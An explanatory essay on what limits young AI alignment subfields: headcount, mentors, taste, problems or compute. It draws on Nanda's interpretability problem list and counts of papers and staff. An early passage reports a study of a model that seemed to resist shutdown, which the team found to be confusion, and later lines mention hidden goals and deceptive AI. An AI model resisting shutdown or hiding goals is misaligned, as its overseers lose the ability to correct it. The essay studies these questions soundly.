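# Are young alignment subfields short of researchers, mentors or good problems?

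## The claim, and how to recognise a bottleneck

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Most of its subfields are young. Some researchers study how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, others write tests for dangerous behaviour, and others work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it.

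Neural networks need explaining because nobody writes their rules by hand. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the outputs are good, so developers get a program that works without knowing how it works. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours described models as grown rather than designed when he interviewed the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Nanda's team had investigated a model that seemed to act to preserve itself. The model might have been resisting shutdown, or it might have misunderstood the situation. These explanations call for very different responses, and a transcript of the model's actions can fit both. A researcher can vary the prompt and watch what changes, or look inside the network for the computation behind the action and test whether disabling it changes the behaviour. The team concluded that the model was confused.

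*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, concludes that the field must solve many open problems before it can deliver most of its scientific and practical benefits. The headcount claim goes further, holding that a subfield like this one has plenty of worthwhile problems that people could solve now, and that it mainly lacks researchers. Nanda made this claim about interpretability in 2022. In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment as a whole had far more exciting directions than researchers.

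Other people name a different scarce input:

- **Mentors.** Newcomers need experienced researchers to supervise their projects, and there are too few. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new alignment researchers, heard this in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025.
- **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing, scoping and dropping problems without guidance. Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), defined it as roughly the ability to choose good problems, and considered it hard to develop. On this view many people can run an experiment and few can pick one worth running.
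- **Good problems.** Earlier arrivals have solved the easy ones, and what remains is too vague to hand to anybody.
- **Compute.** Experiments need processing power, and researchers with sound ideas cannot get enough of it.

The headcount claim and the mentor hypothesis both assume that good problems are plentiful, and people sometimes assert the two together. A reader of MATS's May 2024 report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, commented that if 100 people already worked on interpretability, they would probably be working through most of the valuable problems that a newcomer could solve in weeks or months. A contributor to the report replied that each research agenda could probably absorb more than 100 "Iterators", MATS's name for people who run experiments on set agendas, if not for a lack of managers and, to a lesser extent, money. This reply supports hiring more researchers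 only if someone can manage them.

### A worked example

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would raise useful output most, given the present supply of the others. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a subfield has 40 newcomers, 6 mentors who can each supervise 4 projects, 30 good problems, and compute for 50 projects. Each project takes one newcomer, one supervision slot, one problem and one share of compute, so the smallest supply sets the total:

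projects = min(40, 6 × 4, 30, 50) = 24

Ten more newcomers add no projects; they join the 16 who already have none. A seventh mentor adds 4 projects. An eighth adds only 2, because there are only enough problems for 30 projects, and a ninth adds none until somebody finds more problems.

At the start, 6 good problems are unclaimed while 16 people are waiting for something to do. This can happen even if both the problems and the people are good. A visitor who saw only the list of problems might well conclude that the subfield was short of people.

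In the example, newcomers with enough taste don't need a mentor. If 3 of the 10 extra newcomers could choose and run a project unsupervised, output would rise by 3 projects. The invented ratio of 4 projects per mentor is not far from what practitioners report. In the discussion under *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, the contributor estimated that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. Real mentors don't have a fixed number of slots, though. According to MATS Research, a senior researcher can take on only so many juniors before quality degrades, so overloading a mentor may lead to worse projects rather than fewer.

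### Inputs that partly substitute for one another

Unlike in the example, one input can usually substitute for some of another. Newcomers can learn some things from each other instead of from mentors, and careful experimental design can save compute. Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of output to each input, which is the percentage change in output from a 1% change in that input, holding the others fixed. In the worked example, the elasticity is 1 for mentors and 0 for everything else.

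Suppose instead that output grows as headcount to the power 0.3, again an invented figure. The elasticity is then 0.3 at every size. Doubling headcount raises output by about 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), and doubling output through headcount alone takes about ten times as many people. Extra researchers help here, but a rise in output after hiring would not show that headcount had been the bottleneck, because the same effort might have raised output more if it had gone into mentors or machines.

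Exponents below one appear in real data. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) related scientists' yearly output of papers to their number of coauthors and found exponents of 0.68, 0.52 and 0.51 in three groups. Doubling the coauthors would go with 42% to 60% more papers. Star scientists had the highest exponent, which the paper attributes to management skill. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) discusses a lower estimate, about 0.32, for the return to research effort in the whole US economy. That estimate describes the long-run response of productivity as ideas get harder to find, which is not the quantity in the example, and it rests on an assumption that its data do not support.

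How far an extra researcher helps depends on what the other inputs can stand in for. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make this the test of a possible bottleneck: an input can hold back output to the extent that it complements the others. The usual formula, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to research labour L and research compute K, is

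F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. As σ approaches 0, the formula approaches the rigid case, where the scarcer input alone determines output. At σ = 1 it becomes K^γ L^(1−γ), so the power of 0.3 corresponds to a labour weight of 0.3. Suppose the weights are equal and there is one unit of each input. If σ = 0.5, doubling the researchers raises output by a third, and even an unlimited number of them can only double it. If σ = 2, doubling the researchers raises output by 46%, and adding more can raise it without limit.

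Nobody knows σ for alignment. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it for AI research in general, using how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their ratio of compute to staff between 2014 and 2024 as wages and chip prices moved. When they counted raw compute, they got 2.58, which makes researchers and compute good substitutes. When they counted the number of near-frontier-scale experiments the compute could run, they got −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes them strict complements. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the estimates rest on 27 data points and a good deal of guesswork in the inputs. Still, the difference between them suggests that, within a single subfield, labour may well be the scarce input for work on small models and compute for work on the largest ones.

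Adding researchers can also bring diminishing returns when no other input is in short supply. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models a community whose frontier moves faster as it grows, so each member must spend more time catching up with the others' work. In the model, only about √N of N researchers work at the frontier at any moment. Growing from 100 researchers to 400 would raise the number at the frontier from about 10 to about 20.

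### Papers, people and time

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A count of papers measures activity. A result is useful if other researchers build on it, if it replicates, or if it changes how somebody trains or tests a model. If headcount and papers both double, newcomers can evidently write papers, but the subfield may not have learned twice as much. The exponents for coauthors have the same weakness, since they are based on publication counts.

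Averages are also misleading, because the decision concerns what the next person to join would add, not what existing researchers have achieved. In the example with the power of 0.3, that person adds only 30% of the average researcher's output *even if everyone is equally able*, and less if newcomers are less able. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of researchers in the US, where the share of the workforce in research has tripled since the 1960s, fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. This estimate is based largely on pay. People who leave research earn less than researchers who stay, which in the paper's model means that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. Patent data also suggest a decline. In an appendix to the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) found that inventors who first patented in the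 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, comparing patents granted in the same year. They warn that inexperience could explain some of the gap.

Alignment might not see such a steep fall. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, points out that even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with job performance, and that overworked selectors have little time for each application. If selection is that noisy, the best rejected applicants may be about as good as many of the accepted ones.

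The bottleneck can also change over time, because some of today's newcomers become mentors. MATS Research names this as one of the purposes of training them. Suppose that 2 of the 24 supervised newcomers in the invented subfield become mentors after a few years. Capacity then rises to 32 projects, which ends the shortage of mentors and makes good problems the constraint. The 16 newcomers who never got a project don't add mentors by this route. A shortage of mentors therefore also slows the training of new mentors, and more newcomers would not speed it up. People who expect the important decisions about AI within a few years will care less about the mentors of the 2030s than people who expect those decisions to be decades away.

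### What each hypothesis predicts

The five hypotheses lead to different expectations about things that outsiders can observe.

| Scarce input | Unclaimed problems | Applicants per place | Quality of the marginal paper | Replication | Sudden extra labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Many, and newcomers who try them succeed | Few; places stay empty | Close to the average | New findings hold up as often as old ones | Useful results rise almost in proportion |
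| Mentors | Many, with many abandoned attempts | Many; programmes reject people they would like to take | Good with supervision, poor without | Failures cluster in unsupervised work | Little gain, unless the new workers need no supervision |
| Taste | Long lists, few entries worth the time | Many, yet few can work alone | Competent work on minor questions | Findings often hold but few people use them | Many experiments, crowded onto a few ideas |
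| Good problems | Few, or too vague to start on | Many; even mentors lack projects to offer | Falls as the field grows; small variations on known work | Findings hold but add little, or no agreed test exists | Fast gains on well-defined problems, then a stall |
| Compute | Many, mostly on large models | Many; budgets for machines limit places | Sound, but confined to small models | Findings hold on small models and fail on large ones | Queues for machines; results rise only with compute |

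These are tendencies, and some of the columns don't separate the explanations well. A long queue for fellowships seems to count against the headcount claim, but its defenders can answer that a newcomer with a laptop and a list of problems doesn't need a fellowship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that many also take fewer people than they have room for. A shortage of mentors would explain the queue but not the empty places, which fit better with a shortage of applicants whom the selectors judge ready. Replication is also ambiguous evidence, because haste and weak incentives to check results can produce false findings even in a field with plenty of mentors.

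The most telling observation is how a subfield's output changes when many researchers suddenly join it, but this is also the hardest to find. Normally a promising result attracts researchers, who produce more results, so the number of researchers and the number of results rise together whichever caused the other. Testing whether extra researchers increase output requires a case where they arrived for reasons unrelated to how promising the field looked, while the supply of mentors, problems and compute stayed roughly the same.

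## The 2022 list of 200 open problems in interpretability

People usually say that a young subfield is short of researchers only as a general remark, which makes the claim hard to check. In December 2022, Nanda backed it with a list in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of online posts. The series describes interpretability as a very young field full of valuable problems that a newcomer could solve in weeks or months, and then sets them out. Nanda wrote it mainly for people new to the field and argued that they didn't need much experience to start. In a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, he told an audience with only a rough idea of the subject that the talk was partly an advertisement for the list.

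Newcomers could join in because the experiments needed little computing power and gave quick results, so a mistaken idea wasted little time. A beginner could download a small trained model, or train a tiny one, and examine it with a software library that Nanda had written. Nanda graded the problems by difficulty and starred the ones that excited him most. After learning the basics, a beginner could expect to finish a grade A problem in a few days to two weeks. Grade B problems would take at least several weeks. Grade C problems were harder or vaguer, and might fill an internship of two or three months. Grade D problems were ambitious ideas that still needed a lot of planning.

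Despite its title, the list has 339 numbered entries in a searchable table that a volunteer, Kunvar Thaman, made from it. (The table, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has the same title as the 2025 review but is a separate document.)

| Category | Entries | Grade A | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 | Reverse-engineer one neuron in a one-layer model |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 5 | Explain how a model continues "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday" |
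| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 9 | Train a small model to sort lists and find its method |
| Superposition (storing more features than there are dimensions) | 45 | 6 | Check whether word positions get dimensions of their own |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 6 | Explain why a model learns five-digit addition in sudden steps |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | 10 | Find cases where a standard technique misleads |
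| Image models | 18 | 0 | Look for neurons that control artistic style |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | Explain why an agent pursues the wrong goal in a new setting |
| Learned features | 63 | 25 | Find neurons that respond to LaTeX commands |

Another 169 entries have grade B, 91 have grade C and 15 have grade D. These figures are rough because the table gives a single grade where Nanda often gave a range. Still, by his estimate, more than two thirds of the entries were within a beginner's reach.

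In the introduction to the list, Nanda called good research a difficult skill, "especially hard to gain without mentorship", and warned that mentors were hard to find and that he had little capacity to mentor people. He said he had picked problems where he thought progress would be easiest, and had left out important but less concrete directions.

### Three problems from the list

One grade A problem was to train a small network on modular subtraction and work out its method. Modular arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so that on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda had already reverse-engineered a network that had learned modular addition, and it turned out to use trigonometry. For a clock with p hours and a whole number k, let w = 2πk/p. The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which places it on a circle. It then combines two numbers with the identity

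cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching identity for the sine. Each possible answer c gets a score that depends on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. To subtract b instead of adding it, a network could flip the sign of sin(wb) and leave everything else alone. A newcomer who took this problem therefore had a worked solution to a near-identical one, a correct answer to check against and a model small enough to train easily. The same things limited what anybody could learn from it. Nanda himself guessed that the trigonometry would not carry over to other tasks, and he was less excited about algorithmic problems than about some of the other categories.

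Another grade A problem involved real language models. Given the start of a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John hands milk to somebody, GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" as the next word. Earlier researchers had traced this behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the network's components said to carry it out. The circuit contained 25 attention heads, which move information from one word to another. Nanda asked whether similar models from Stanford contain the same circuit, and expected that a beginner could copy the original code almost exactly. The answer has wider consequences than the one about subtraction, because researchers have to start again with each new model if every model solves the task in its own way.

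Nanda also asked how far anybody could get in reverse-engineering a single neuron in a one-layer language model, a problem graded B to C. In such a model, a neuron acts directly on the output. Leaving aside a rescaling step, it changes the score of each possible next word by its activation times a fixed number for that word, so it is easy to read off which words the neuron promotes. Explaining what makes the neuron activate is much harder, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Nanda knew of nobody who had managed it.

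### What became of the list

There seems to be no full tally of which problems people have solved. The best record is a public sign-up sheet, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, which a reader called Jay Bailey made so that people could scan the problems quickly. In the announcement post, *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, Bailey hoped it would also help people find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. Of the first 98 rows, which cover the first three categories and the start of the fourth, about 18 list existing work, about 10 have only the name of somebody who planned to try, and about 70 are blank.

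Beginners seem to have solved beginner problems. At least 7 of the 13 rows with grade A list a result, compared with 11 of the other 85. One person posted code for the sorting problem, another wrote up the circuit in the Stanford models, and a student offered a partial solution to modular subtraction in a final course project. The seven results are code, notebooks, shared documents and a blog post rather than research papers. Five of the harder problems have links to papers, including one about the attention heads that continue sequences such as the days of the week. The sheet lists no result for the neuron in the one-layer model, or for any of the other 22 problems about toy language models.

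These counts miss some work, because an entry appears only if somebody leaves a comment. *Experiments in Superposition*, by Thaman, Rigg and colleagues, describes four small projects that the list inspired. In one, they reproduced an Anthropic study of how toy networks compute in superposition and extended it to a variety of functions. Two problems in the sheet describe nearly the same project, but neither row lists a result. (Nanda's name is also on the report, so the group probably had some guidance.) Another version of the list, *Card View for COP*, marks existing work on only 13 of the 339 problems, and includes half of the 18 problems with work listed in the sheet's first 98 rows.

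The sheet can also overstate the list's influence. A paper may answer one of Nanda's questions without having been influenced by him, and volunteers sometimes matched papers to problems afterwards. One entry lists a paper with only the note that it "may tackle" the problem.

Even allowing for missing entries, a shortage of people is a poor explanation for so many blanks. Suppose that every grade A problem takes two weeks and every grade B problem six, which is a guess, since Nanda wrote only "several weeks". All 233 of them then come to

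64 × 2 + 169 × 6 = 1,142 person-weeks,

or about 25 people working for a year. If everything took twice as long, 50 people could have finished in a year, and by 2025 the field had hundreds. Most of them must have thought that they had something better to do.

Nanda came to agree with them, and in July 2024 he added a notice that the list was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. He gave sparse autoencoders as an example of what it lacked. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features, and researchers hope each feature has one meaning. This method changed which problems mattered. Most of the 63 entries on learned features, for instance, involve looking at individual neurons, whereas a sparse autoencoder is used to find meaningful combinations of them.

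Around the same time, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own list of project ideas. Its interpretability team wrote that earlier lists like Nanda's had been very useful to people entering the field, but that many of his ideas no longer reflected the frontier. Much of the new list concerned sparse autoencoders and related methods, and it also became outdated quickly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025.

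Some newcomers kept using the old list after Nanda's notice, and at least five people added their names to the sheet. One of them chose five-digit addition in April 2025, although the sheet links to an October 2023 explanation of it. A mentor could have redirected this person in one conversation.

The list is therefore good evidence that doable problems existed, but much weaker evidence that they were valuable. Nanda selected for ease of progress, and the easiest problems tended to be close copies of something researchers already understood. The taste hypothesis predicts a long list with few entries worth an expert's time. Such a list doesn't rule out the headcount claim, since people may have left some good problems alone because they were busy with better ones.

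The list can also be defended as training, whatever its results. Nanda told readers that a project which flopped but left them with skills and experience was "still a big win". Modular subtraction is a sensible exercise by that standard, much like the old experiments that physics students repeat. The list would then be best judged by how many people tried a problem and later became productive researchers, which nobody appears to have tracked.

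### Problems that need a method first

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2025 review, presents the views of about 30 researchers from 18 organisations, including Nanda. Apollo Research combined their views for the funder Schmidt Sciences. Few of its problems resemble the exercises in the 2022 list. The review divides reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing whether the description is right, and it lists unsolved questions of method at every step.

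The difficulty of splitting a network into parts already appears with two neurons. Suppose that some input gives them activations of 3 and 1. One way to describe this is as 3 units of the first neuron's direction and 1 unit of the second's. Another uses the diagonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1):

(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly. If the network represents the intention to refuse a request along (1, 1), then the second description is informative and the first is confusing, but we can't tell this from the numbers 3 and 1. Real layers have thousands of neurons and far more candidate directions. A sparse autoencoder looks for descriptions that use few features at a time, which narrows the choice by assuming that the network works that way. One project that Apollo Research proposed in 2024 was to find a test that distinguishes the network's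 real features from a made-up set when both reconstruct an activation. A hundred beginners could each train another sparse autoencoder without making progress on this, because somebody first has to work out what would count as an answer.

The 2022 list, *200 COP in MI*, had touched on such questions in its post on techniques, where Nanda observed that the field had no established toolkit or standard of evidence. Researchers commonly test whether an attention head matters by deleting it and measuring how much worse the model gets. But when they delete an important head in GPT-2 Small's circuit for "John and Mary", other heads partly compensate, so the test understates the deleted head's contribution. Looking for more failures of this kind was a grade A problem. Deciding what should replace the test, which takes more judgement than labour, is a question for the 2025 review.

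Newcomers can still do some useful work while questions of method remain unsolved. Apollo Research's list includes fairly well-defined tasks, such as checking whether shuffling a sparse autoencoder's training data matters and building public benchmarks to compare autoencoders. But the value of the results depends on whether sparse autoencoders are the right tool, and completing more of these tasks may not settle that.

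### Was the field still short of people?

Within about a year of Nanda's list, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), a survey of the whole field, suggested with low confidence that interpretability "probably has its share of people by now". It also described interpretability as an excellent way into alignment, with lots of "pre-chewed projects", which may be part of the reason it filled up. Newcomers will probably choose a subfield with a graded list of problems over one without, even if the other needs people more. The next person might therefore be more useful elsewhere, even if interpretability still has plenty of work left.

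In mid-2025, Nanda was more favourable to growth. When Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours and said the field had grown from a handful of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds, Nanda put the number at a couple of hundred and considered this small. He compared the field with neuroscience: interpretability researchers can read every number in a neural network and rerun it with one thing changed, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, but they are few and have only recently begun.

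Nanda also still thought that outsiders could do useful work. When his team investigated the model that seemed to resist being shut down, they only needed to read its written reasoning and vary the prompt. He said that the study hadn't needed a team at a large company, and that anybody could do this kind of research on a good open-weight model, whose parameters outsiders can download. He had made a similar claim in 2022 about a different sort of problem.

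Nanda had changed his mind about which problems deserved the effort. He had entered the field hoping to understand nearly everything important inside a network, and by 2025 he thought this hadn't worked out very well. He now saw practical uses of interpretability, such as cheap monitoring for misuse, as low risk with modest rewards, and ambitious reverse engineering at the level of neurons as high risk with high rewards. He placed what he called model biology between the two. It studies broader questions, such as whether a model has goals or why it did something strange. Most of the 2022 list belongs with the ambitious reverse engineering. Nanda didn't regret the attempt, and he warned against cutting investment in the field. He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one.

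He had also become more demanding about evidence. He said that several explanations often fit the same observations, and that researchers easily grow attached to one of them. Follow-up work had found errors in one of his papers on toy models. He now preferred papers that showed a technique succeeding at a real task, such as helping a team find a hidden goal in a model faster than teams without it. Few of the grade A problems from 2022 would meet that standard.

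In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, encouraged researchers in companies, universities and non-profits to work on interpretability. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Nanda also wanted the field to grow, but argued in the same year that neither interpretability nor any other method would reliably find deceptive AI. Even slow progress on neurons and circuits could justify many more researchers if Amodei's goal is within reach. But if Nanda is right, new researchers would do better to work on practical problems, and the 2022 list contained very few of them.

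## Counting the people and the papers, 2019 to 2026

Nanda's figure of a couple of hundred interpretability researchers was an informal guess. Better counts exist for AI safety as a whole, which includes alignment and work on preventing misuse and other harms. Safety papers have multiplied much faster than other machine learning papers, which would be surprising if safety had struggled to attract researchers. They have also multiplied much faster than the staff of organisations that specialise in safety.

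### The papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 on by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers as AI safety.

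| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions throughout, so laxer reviewing can't explain much of the rise.

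The model also gave each safety paper one of 17 subfields. The descriptions below give the usual meaning of each name.

| Subfield | Papers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | The computations behind a model's behaviour |
| Alignment training | 457 | Training models to do what people intend |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Withstanding inputs designed to cause errors |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Attacking a model to find its failures |
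| Safeguards | 199 | Filters and other barriers to misuse |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Supervising work that people can't easily check |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Testing for skills such as hacking |
| Monitoring | 53 | Watching a model's reasoning and actions in use |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Risks from several AI systems interacting |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Models that hide what they are doing |
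| Agent foundations | 27 | Mathematical theory of goal-directed agents |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Rules for developers and users |
| Control | 9 | Limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | Predicting AI progress and planning for it |
| Model organisms | 5 | Models deliberately given a flaw for study |
| Biorisk | 3 | Help with biological weapons |
| AI welfare | 2 | Whether AI systems' interests matter morally |

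Interpretability accounts for 28% of the papers, and the top four subfields for 73%. Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023, within a year of Nanda's list, although all of safety had only 101 papers at that point. The small numbers at the bottom are less informative because each paper gets a single label. For example, a study of a model deliberately trained to deceive might count under scheming and deception and not under model organisms.

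The dataset leaves out workshop papers, rejected papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the time it takes to write a paper deters safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. The work of the people most committed to the field may therefore be the least likely to appear at conferences.

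A second count, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026), starts from citations. A former quantitative trader who was new to the field collected about 350 safety papers, then roughly 8,000 more that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude read those it confidently judged to be about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, compared with 2,319 at the three conferences over the same period. It has its own bias, since papers far from the original 350 are less likely to be included.

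### The people

Stephen McAleese has counted the field's staff twice. For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese estimated the number at each organisation from staff pages, replies from employees, publication records and LinkedIn. The total was 277 full-time technical researchers, rounded to about 300. This included 80 in a catch-all category for independent researchers, students and people on training programmes. The low estimates add up to 99 and the high estimates to 558.

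The 2025 count lists 70 technical organisations, and the active ones have the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff. McAleese rounds this to 600 and adds about 500 people in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. An exponential curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 rises by 21% a year.

On these figures, technical staff doubled in three years, but the two counts use different methods. The later count lists each organisation at its present size in every year since its founding, so it shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. This overstates the early totals and understates growth. Organisations that existed by 2022 account for about 400 FTEs in the later count, which would mean growth of only about 50% by 2025. The two published totals, 277 and 620, give 2.2-fold growth. A doubling lies between these estimates, and the higher one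 is probably too high because the first count missed some organisations.

The totals are also uncertain. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appears twice in the 2025 table, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years had all been upward, and calculated that a similar revision would raise the current figure by 50% to 100%.

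Others estimate several thousand, mainly because they count different people. McAleese's table includes some university groups, but it omits most academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, as well as company researchers who spend part of their time on it. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, 80,000 Hours says the combined total of 1,100 may be an undercount for this reason, and estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major risks from AI. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is fairly confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment alone. Neither estimate comes with a list that outsiders could check. An earlier estimate, in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, was 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000.

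A fuller count may settle some of this. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes a project for MATS to record the headcount and spending of every safety organisation, mostly from public information.

Even a rough headcount shows that conference papers are a poor measure of some subfields. Three organisations that McAleese lists under evaluations (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute) have about 100 FTEs between them, yet the conferences accepted only 55 papers on dangerous capabilities in more than seven years. Organisations listed under interpretability have about 120 FTEs, and that subfield has 657 papers. The categories don't match exactly, but a tenfold difference in productivity seems unlikely. University researchers probably write many of the interpretability papers, and evaluators probably publish much of their work as reports. Control has only 9 papers,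 although Redwood Research, which specialises in it, has about 10 FTEs.

### Why papers outgrew staff

Between 2022 and 2025 the counted technical staff roughly doubled, while safety papers at the three conferences rose 15.5-fold, from 48 to 744. There was about one paper for every six counted staff in 2022, but there were more papers than counted staff in 2025.

McAleese had expected papers and people to grow together. The 2022 estimate used Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about how unequally authors publish. If C authors have one publication each, the number with x publications is about C/x^n. For posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, McAleese found that n = 2.3 fitted best. With C = 80, about 80 authors have one post, 16 have two and 6 have three. Summing over all x, the total number of posts is

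C × (1 + 2^(−1.3) + 3^(−1.3) + …),

so doubling C doubles the total. This follows from assuming that newcomers have the same mix of prolific and occasional authors as everybody else, and that the count includes everyone who publishes. The second assumption clearly fails for the conference papers.

Part of the growth has nothing to do with safety. The conferences accepted 2.45 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, while safety's share rose 6.3-fold:

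2.45 × 6.3 ≈ 15.5

If safety's share of papers had stayed at its 2022 level, there would have been about 118 safety papers in 2025. Anything that helped all machine-learning researchers equally belongs in the first factor, overall growth. AI assistance with code and writing may be one such thing. It could explain the second factor, the rise in safety's share, only if it helped safety researchers much more than their colleagues. The timing also fits poorly, because safety papers rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, almost fourfold, when language models could do much less of a researcher's work than they can now.

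Entrants from outside the safety organisations account for more of the rise. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* also searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgments for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found at least one of these in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available. Papers with no such connection therefore rose from 4 to 804, accounting for about 85% of the increase. The search probably missed around a tenth of the connections, but correcting for this would add only about 17 papers to the 150.

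The search also counted papers that qualified through only one coauthor or a grant. It found 120 papers crediting the funder Open Philanthropy, though many of their authors may not appear in any headcount of safety organisations. Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers but had researchers on 107, which, according to the study, suggests that company researchers often mentor and coauthor work that others lead. In an earlier reply to the forum question *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that safety work was growing faster in universities than in new organisations.

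The same figures limit how much the established researchers can have sped up. According to the study, the tracked organisations and funders back more papers every year, so they can't have backed many more than 150 of the 744 papers in 2025. If they backed between half and all of the 48 papers in 2022, their output rose three- to sixfold at most. With twice the staff, that is at most 1.5 to 3 times as many papers per person. This is a substantial increase, but other people account for most of the 15.5-fold rise in papers.

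Some of these papers may be familiar research under a new name. The classifier applied the same instructions to every year, so the study's definition didn't broaden. But it was given only titles and abstracts, and researchers choose how to describe their work. A method for explaining a network's decisions might have been described as explainability research in 2020, and a similar one might be classified as safety research today if its abstract mentions misaligned models. *You should go to ML conferences* (2024) observed that safety concerns had become part of the motivation for hundreds of papers. The size of this effect is unknown, but one could estimate it by removing the mentions of safety from a sample of abstracts and classifying them again.

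Definitions clearly affect safety's measured share of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, from a group at Georgetown University, used a broader definition and put the share at 2% between 2017 and 2022, while in the conference data it never exceeded 1% in those years.

Researchers may also have moved existing kinds of work from forums to conferences. In the discussion under the 2022 headcount, McAleese cited a study that found fewer than 20 new Alignment Forum posts and preprints in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022, with the number of posts growing faster than the number of preprints. The conferences accepted only 48 safety papers in 2022, so many more could have appeared there later without anyone doing more research. Such a shift probably matters most for the safety organisations, since academics had always submitted to conferences, and it would make the increase in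 papers per person smaller still.

### What this means for the headcount claim

Hundreds of outsiders started publishing safety research within a few years, most without any visible link to a safety organisation or funder. This rules out a simple version of the headcount claim, that few people are willing to do and publish such research. Interpretability in particular has plenty of people who want to write papers about it.

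A shortage of mentors is still possible. Most of the growth was outside the organisations that say they lack mentors, and university students usually already have a supervisor and some access to compute. Outside groups may have grown faster partly because they had both. But a professor who supervises machine-learning projects well doesn't necessarily know which safety problems matter, so taste in problems could be scarce even in well-supervised groups.

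The counts also can't show what would have happened with more or fewer researchers, because the surge followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which made language models famous and gave researchers many new things to study.

They also don't show how useful the next paper would be. ETO found that safety papers averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI papers in general, which suggests that other researchers were paying attention. But those papers appeared before most of the surge. The compiler of the citation-based database, who had spent about a month in the field, had the impression that most of its papers weren't substantive. The compiler blamed academic careers that reward novel, well-cited work whether or not it reduces the risk of catastrophe. *You should go to ML conferences* was more positive, with a guess that the conferences had two to three times as much relevant work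 as the safety community's own channels, though also more noise.

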